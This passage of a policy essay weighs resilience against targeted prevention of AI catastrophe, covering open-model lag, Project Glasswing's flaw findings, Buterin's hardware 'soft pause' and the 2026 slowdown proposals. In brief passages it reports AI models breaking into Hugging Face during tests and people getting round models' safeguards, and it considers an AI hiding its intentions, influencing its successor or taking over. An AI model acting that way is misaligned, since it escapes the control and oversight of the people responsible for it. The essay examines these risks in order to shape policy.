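| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability | 3.4 |
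| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, long simulated attack | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models*, undated | Public tests | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models*, undated | Private tests | 8 to 10 |

The choice of test can therefore double the estimate, even for a single model. Open models may do relatively well on public tests because their developers train them on similar questions. The trend is also unclear. AISI found that the lag in hacking was shorter than in 2025, when it was between six and ten months, but Epoch's later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's new range. AISI also warns that its result does not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability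 that leading closed models made in April 2026.

These figures all measure how long open models take to reach a given level, not how far they are below the best model available. That is the right measure for misuse, since a terrorist only needs a model that is good enough. But it is only a rough guide to the length of the buffer, which could start earlier if a developer warned people about a capability before releasing the model, or end earlier if somebody stole the weights or got around a closed model's safeguards.

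### How long society is exposed

If work on a defence starts when the capability first appears, a simple formula gives the time for which society is exposed:

exposure = time the defence takes − length of the buffer

If the result is negative, the defence is ready in time and the exposure is zero. The table applies the formula to three defences. The times are illustrative assumptions, not estimates.

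| Defence | Time it takes | Exposure with a 6-month buffer | With a 12-month buffer | With no buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fix | 1 month | None | None | 1 month |
| DNA-synthesis screening | 2 years | 1.5 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| Better ventilation | 10 years | 9.5 years | 9 years | 10 years |

The disagreement about the length of the lag makes little difference to these three defences, because with any lag between 3 and 12 months the software fix arrives in time and the other two arrive late. The length matters more for work that takes several months, such as Anthropic and OpenAI's plan to replace their weak encryption by the middle of 2027.

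For slow defences, starting early helps much more than restricting access. If governments began work on DNA screening 18 months before the capability appeared, a six-month buffer would be enough. Without that head start, the buffer would have to last two years. Improving ventilation without a head start would require a ten-year buffer, which is close to the long-term nonproliferation that Toner rejects. Cleaner air would also have to work much better than it has in trials so far.

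Even a defence that is quick to build can leave people exposed if work on it starts late. Suppose a dangerous capability becomes widely available six months after it is first developed. If officials took a year to recognize the danger and the fix took another month, people would be exposed for seven months.

Exposure does not mean an attack will happen. If the chance of a successful attack were 1 per cent a month, the chance of at least one would be about 17 per cent over 1.5 years and 68 per cent over 9.5 years. A society might accept the lower figure for an attack it could recover from, but not for one that could end humanity.

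The buffer may already have run out for models that help novices create known pathogens, which Toner thought had begun in 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that by July 2026 models had outperformed PhD-level experts on some biological and chemical tests, and people could consistently get around the models' safeguards. Yet it still listed worldwide screening of DNA orders as a research priority. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives DNA screening as an example of a resilience measure and calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". If a novice can now make a weapon with a model's help, the defence was not ready in time, but high test scores do not prove that one can.

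### Giving defenders the models first

Two companies tried to use such a delay in 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at hacking, while keeping it from the public. A month later, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected defenders. A source told Axios that this model was roughly as capable as Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor therefore lasted about a month, though OpenAI also restricted access.

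Early results were impressive where organizations could repair their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Businesses using a less capable public model fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were working on their own code, according to Anthropic.

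Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The usual deadline is 90 days, so it was still early, but several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

By November Anthropic had listed 37,966 possible software flaws. VulnCheck complains in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the list had grown by nearly 12,000 since September, while the number marked as fixed had risen by only 15, to 217. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Cornelißen (2026) checked its figures in *Glasswing* and found that Anthropic itself counted 629 fixes. Neither count includes repairs that Glasswing's partners made privately to their own products.

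Even 629 is only about 12 per cent of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Some reports were probably too recent to have been acted on, and others were mistaken. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

Companies can take over some of this work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This saves volunteers from sorting through false alarms, but somebody still has to write and install the fixes.

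Publishing a fix can also help attackers. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Once a fix is public, defenders may therefore have only days to install it, however long the original buffer was.

Early access also reached few of the organizations that need it. In June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners, including power, water and healthcare organizations. But Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools, and it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI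 argued that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

The buffer helped in 2026, mainly where the people with early access were also responsible for the software and had engineers to repair it. A government that wanted the same result for DNA screening would have to put someone in charge of the screening and pay for the work.

### When there is no buffer

The delay gives defenders no time if the leading model itself causes the failure. The AI break-ins of 2026 happened during companies' own tests, so the danger did not depend on anyone else getting the models. Defenders also get no time if the attacker is the company or government that controls the model. Even a software fix that takes one month would then leave people exposed for that long, and an attacker with the strongest AI might need less time.

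Lengthening the buffer could increase this danger. If governments keep a capability away from terrorists for an extra year, they protect people from many weak attackers, but they also give the capability's owner another year without a comparable rival, which can make one strong attacker more powerful.

This is why some supporters of diffusion want capabilities to spread widely as well as gradually. There is a little evidence that this helps. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, in its defence, according to The Next Web. Although OpenAI's models were not trying to take over the world, an open model was useful against those of a leading company.

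Countries may also have selfish reasons to prepare. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that a country that handles AI accidents well could eventually benefit more from AI than one that developed it first but suffered more damage. He is writing about futures with frequent accidents that fall well short of global catastrophe. His argument gives governments a reason to invest in resilience, but it does not extend to irrecoverable failure, because a country cannot catch up afterward.

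Toner does not claim that buffers solve these problems. She writes that people have much experience with dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none with machines more capable than themselves. She is pessimistic about society's chances even against misuse if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She is more open to restrictions on the most advanced systems, such as export controls on chips, because training those systems can take hundreds of thousands of chips and few organizations can obtain that many.

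## Adding targeted prevention to resilience

Targeted prevention means stopping a narrow class of the worst outcomes at their source and leaving the rest to adaptation. Toner, for example, is open to restricting the most advanced systems. Buterin has gone further and described a way to slow or stop the world's AI hardware in an emergency. Narayanan and Kapoor reject most limits on who may build AI but have endorsed some preventive measures.

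### When later layers fail together

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg set out a simple model of extinction in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). A disaster has to start, then spread across the world, then kill everyone. People can try to stop it at each of these three layers, and the risk of extinction is the product of the chances that they fail:

risk = chance it starts × chance it then spreads × chance it then kills everyone

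If the three chances are 10, 20 and 50 per cent, the risk is 1 per cent. Halving any of them halves the risk, so a society can work on whichever is easiest to halve. For an ordinary pandemic, the easiest may well be the second or third.

A hostile superintelligence might defeat the last two layers at once, because the abilities that let it spread would also help it kill the survivors. The risk would then be 10 per cent, and only prevention would reduce it. The table combines the two cases, on the assumption that some disasters always defeat the last two layers and the rest have the original odds of doing so.

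| Share of disasters that defeat the last two layers | Total risk | If people halve the chance that any disaster starts | If people halve the chance that an ordinary disaster spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1.9% | 0.95% | 1.45% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 2.75% | 5.25% |
| All | 10% | 5% | 10% |

In the second row, only one disaster in ten defeats the later layers, but those disasters account for more than half of the risk. Halving their number, without preventing any others, would cut the total from 1.9 to 1.4 per cent, slightly more than halving the spread of all the ordinary disasters would. This is the strongest argument for targeted prevention, although nobody knows the true share of such disasters.

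### Liability

In *d/acc: one year later*, Vitalik Buterin acknowledged that his 2023 essay had offered no specific way to slow down dangerous work. He then considered which regulations he would support if the risk from AI were high and superintelligence perhaps five years away.

He was wary of rules that fit only current technology. SB-1047, a California bill, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million. He also thought militaries were the most likely cause of a superintelligence disaster, and governments tend to exempt their militaries from safety rules.

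His first answer was legal liability, which does not require legislators to predict how AI will develop. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI does. Users who might have to pay for damage have a reason to prefer tools that follow instructions over agents that act on their own. But many users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider liability for deployers, who offer AI as a service, and developers, who build it.

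Buterin also proposed liability for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over during an attack. If an AI hacked a laboratory's DNA synthesizer and made a pathogen, the laboratory would share the liability. Owners would then have a financial reason to do some of the security work that markets neglect.

Liability is much weaker against the worst outcomes, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $50 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $10 billion, so it has far too little reason to be careful. After human extinction it would pay nothing, since nobody would be left to sue. Liability can still help indirectly when the precautions that prevent small, expensive accidents also prevent large ones.

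### A brake on the world's computing power

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to impose a "soft pause" by cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. He thinks a year of emergency effort could easily achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

Manufacturers would put a secure chip in industrial-scale AI hardware. To keep running, the hardware would need new digital signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. If any of the three refused to sign, the hardware would stop. The same signatures would work for every device, so the signers could not stop one country's machines and leave another's running. Inspectors could check random samples of the hardware.

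This design addresses Buterin's worry about armed forces, because exempting an army's chips is harder than exempting an army from a law. It also excludes consumer computers, so governments would not need to put kill switches in laptops. Buterin prefers it to the strategy of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to gain a decisive lead and then make China accept limits.

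Requiring all three signatures makes a real emergency stop easier, but it also makes accidental stops more likely. The three bodies would have to provide 156 signatures a year. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to arrive, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year would be about 14 per cent.

The brake would also take years to install. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new machine had the chip, older machines without it would still provide half of the total after one year. Governments could cut the total by 90 per cent only after a little over three years, and by 99 per cent only after nearly seven. Replacing old machines would shorten the wait, but governments would still have to start well before the emergency.

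Even a large cut in computing power would slow AI research rather than stop it. If labour and computing power matter about equally, as Ajeya Cotra assumes, a 90 per cent cut with the same number of human researchers would leave the rate of discovery at about 32 per cent of its previous level, and a 99 per cent cut would leave it at 10 per cent. If AI systems did most of the research, the cut would also reduce the available labour, and the slowdown would be much greater.

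Buterin admits that liability and the soft pause are "only temporary stopgaps". He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. The pause is therefore useful mainly for the defences people complete while it lasts. Two years might be enough to set up worldwide screening of DNA orders, but probably not to refit the world's buildings with clean-air systems.

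### What Buterin said about a pause in 2026

Buterin was still recommending this brake when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to AI data centres in December 2025. Basu (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call*, reports that Buterin preferred his own plan. Sanders wanted to stop construction immediately, while Buterin wanted to be able to stop the machines later.

He sounded more worried in February, when he replied to a developer who had built an AI agent to earn money, improve itself and copy itself. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* quotes his warning that more powerful AI would raise the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome".

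On 9 July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Two days later, Buterin wrote that he was open to slowing or pausing AI development if circumstances justified it, according to RT en Español's *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios* (2026). He feared proposals that would leave a few governments or large companies in control. He suggested that people with different expectations agree in advance on indicators of serious danger, such as a severe economic crisis or a large-scale security threat. He also said nobody yet had a fully satisfactory plan for superintelligence.

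*Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), his fullest statement that year, opposes one particular kind of pause. The blogger Scott Alexander had defended "Plan C", in which safety-minded companies race to get as far ahead as possible, pause together just before AI becomes truly dangerous, and work on making it safe until their rivals have almost caught up. Buterin objects that this is equivalent to openly racing for dominance. He would judge a strategy by what would happen if everyone followed it. If several companies each decided they were the responsible ones, all of them would speed up.

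Plan C also limits the pause to the length of the lead. A company six months ahead can stop for at most six months, and rivals with less careful designs may catch up in that time. Buterin's soft pause would stop everyone at once, so its length would not depend on anyone's lead.

EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he instead proposes spreading defensive AI widely and physically splitting a model's weights between jurisdictions, so that no single organization holds all of them. As with the three signatures, several parties would have to agree before anyone could use the system. But Buterin also sympathizes with companies that publish their weights, and published weights can't be kept split because anyone can download all of them. If an open model became dangerous and could run on ordinary computers, the brake on industrial hardware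 would not stop it.

### Four groups of resilience policy

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect a compromise between their view and fear of superintelligence to work well. Protecting people from a superintelligence may require central control, but they think that protecting people from each other requires spreading power and resources. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they divide resilience policies into four groups:

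1. Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
2. Building the capacity for good policy and technical defences, for example by funding research on risks, hiring technical experts in government and improving international cooperation.
3. Taking measures that help whatever AI becomes, including early warning systems, defences against known risks, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
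4. Spreading AI and authority over it, through competition, open models, wide access for defenders and several regulators instead of one.

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies and hope that people on all sides will support them. Because the fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control, they recommend pursuing it cautiously and staying ready to change course.

Some of these policies would be easy to reverse and others impossible. A government can merge its regulators or end a subsidy for competition, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Anyone who wants to stay ready to change course therefore has a good reason to treat open models separately from the rest of the fourth group, and to be more careful with each release as models approach dangerous capabilities.

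### The case against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation partly because they think governments could not enforce it. Many organizations publish their code, data and training methods, and a rich country can afford even the most expensive models. Criminals can ignore licensing rules. Like Toner, they expect falling training costs to make monitoring harder every year, so the restrictions would have to keep getting harsher.

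Their second argument is that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If only a few companies can build powerful models, thousands of products will depend on the same few models, and an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit it everywhere. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. A society that relied on keeping AI scarce would also be poorly prepared if someone leaked a model's weights or an enemy learned to train its own. And only researchers at those few companies would have the deep access that some safety research needs.

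Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that developers who do not trust users may give AI systems more autonomy and access, the kinds of power that could make those systems dangerous. Developers may let the AI itself decide which requests are safe, then give it access to people's data so that it can judge better. For example, a chatbot might read a person's search history to find out whether a question about chemicals is innocent.

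These are good arguments against leaving powerful AI in a few hands, but they do not all apply to a pause. Buterin's brake would reduce everyone's computing power rather than reserve it for approved companies. The secure chip would still be a single point of failure, because one flaw in a shared design could let an attacker disable the brake everywhere or shut down the world's AI hardware. Using several independent chip designs would reduce that danger.

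Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about enforcement is also strongest against permanent restrictions. As costs fall, a rule meant to keep a capability scarce for decades would eventually become unenforceable. Falling costs are much less of a problem for a two-year slowdown at the frontier, where training still requires enormous numbers of chips.

### Prevention that both sides support

In the joint Asterisk essay, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with three *AI 2027* authors that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions. The *AI 2027* authors might accept such control if developers rigorously showed that the AI was safe, but they think such proof is far off.

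This would prevent some catastrophes early, because an AI without such control would find it harder to take over. Including technology companies is especially important, because an AI that ran a company's research could influence its successor even if no hospital or army had ever used it.

All five also wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors to examine models during training as well as at the end. They wanted legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and more technical expertise in government. They also asked governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid gains in capability that a company has not disclosed.

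The essay does not settle what a government should do if it finds one. One side might want an immediate halt, while the other might first want to know whether the system had gained any real power. Finding out early would still help, because a government that learned of the gains only after the company had finished would have no decision left to make.

### A pause that waits for a warning

Buterin would use the soft pause after "warning signs" that a nearly superintelligent AI was risking catastrophic damage. His plan therefore shares much of the weakness of warnings, because somebody has to notice and understand the signs first.

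The hardware would help with the later steps. If each of the five steps from incident to timely action has an 80 per cent chance of success, the overall chance is 33 per cent. A brake that made action certain and always fast enough would eliminate the risk of failure at the last two steps, raising the overall chance to 51 per cent. The remaining 49 per cent chance of failure would come from the earlier steps, because officials cannot respond to a danger they have missed.

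Agreeing on indicators beforehand should reduce arguments about whether a warning counts. But Buterin's examples, economic crises and large security threats, are visible harms, and an AI hiding its intentions would try to avoid causing them. Indicators of how much of a company's research is done by AI would be more useful against that danger, because they do not depend on harm occurring first.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, distinguishes three abilities people need, which are making progress on safety, evaluating risk, and restraining development when safety requires it (Carlsmith, 2026). Buterin's brake would let people restrain development, but without good risk evaluation they wouldn't know when to use it.

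Companies face a similar problem when they promise to pause only if others do. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) argues that such promises require companies to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, and that companies rarely do so. Irving would prefer one leading company to stop its capability research first, move those researchers to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. That pause could begin without a warning, though it might end before achieving much.

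Governments could also reverse the burden of proof. Buterin's three bodies could sign only after developers had provided evidence that their systems were safe, so the machines would stop whenever that evidence was missing. This would protect people better against dangers that give no warning. It would also have a much larger downside, because it would shut down useful systems along with dangerous ones whenever the evidence of their safety was weak.

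### The slowdown proposals of late 2026

In 2026, proposals to slow AI gained support within the industry. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Like Buterin, they wanted to make a slowdown possible before it became urgent.

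In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, distrusted Amodei. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself.

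Amodei (2026) partly answers this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by calling for binding laws. The proposal includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators who work inside companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

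The waiting period avoids the main weakness of Buterin's trigger, because it would apply whether or not anybody had seen a warning. It would also give evaluators time to look for problems before a model could influence its successor. But it would be short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how long different waiting periods would delay two milestones:

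| Waiting period | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic is trying voluntarily | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a very uncertain model. The estimate for 60 to 90 days generously assumes the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, but Amodei would apply it only to significantly more capable models.

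Anthropic also delayed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland calculates that this six-week delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continued, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Slowing one part of AI development therefore achieves little if a company can keep working on the rest.

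Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible while it negotiates one. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

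International commitments were much weaker. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The promises resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's "no regret" policies and would not by themselves stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

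### How much of the conclusion they accept

According to Premise 5, adaptation is not enough and people must prevent irrecoverable failures at their source. Buterin agrees that adaptation is not enough if superintelligence is dangerous and close. But he sees prevention as a temporary measure to gain time to finish the defences, because he expects cheaper computing to eventually defeat any attempt to slow AI development. A critic can reply that defences against superintelligence may never be finished, in which case a two-year pause would only postpone the failure.

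Narayanan and Kapoor accept less targeted prevention, and how much they accept depends on what counts as the source of the danger. If the source is an AI gaining control of something critical, they already support preventing that. But they generally do not support preventing the development of very capable AI, because they think people can avoid giving such a system dangerous power.

Recursive self-improvement involves both points, since an AI that builds its own successor is gaining power and increasing capability. Narayanan would rather regulate that loop than limit computing power, which puts him fairly close to Amodei's waiting period. He considers the fully closed loop a future possibility, whereas Lifland wants to pause before anyone completes it.
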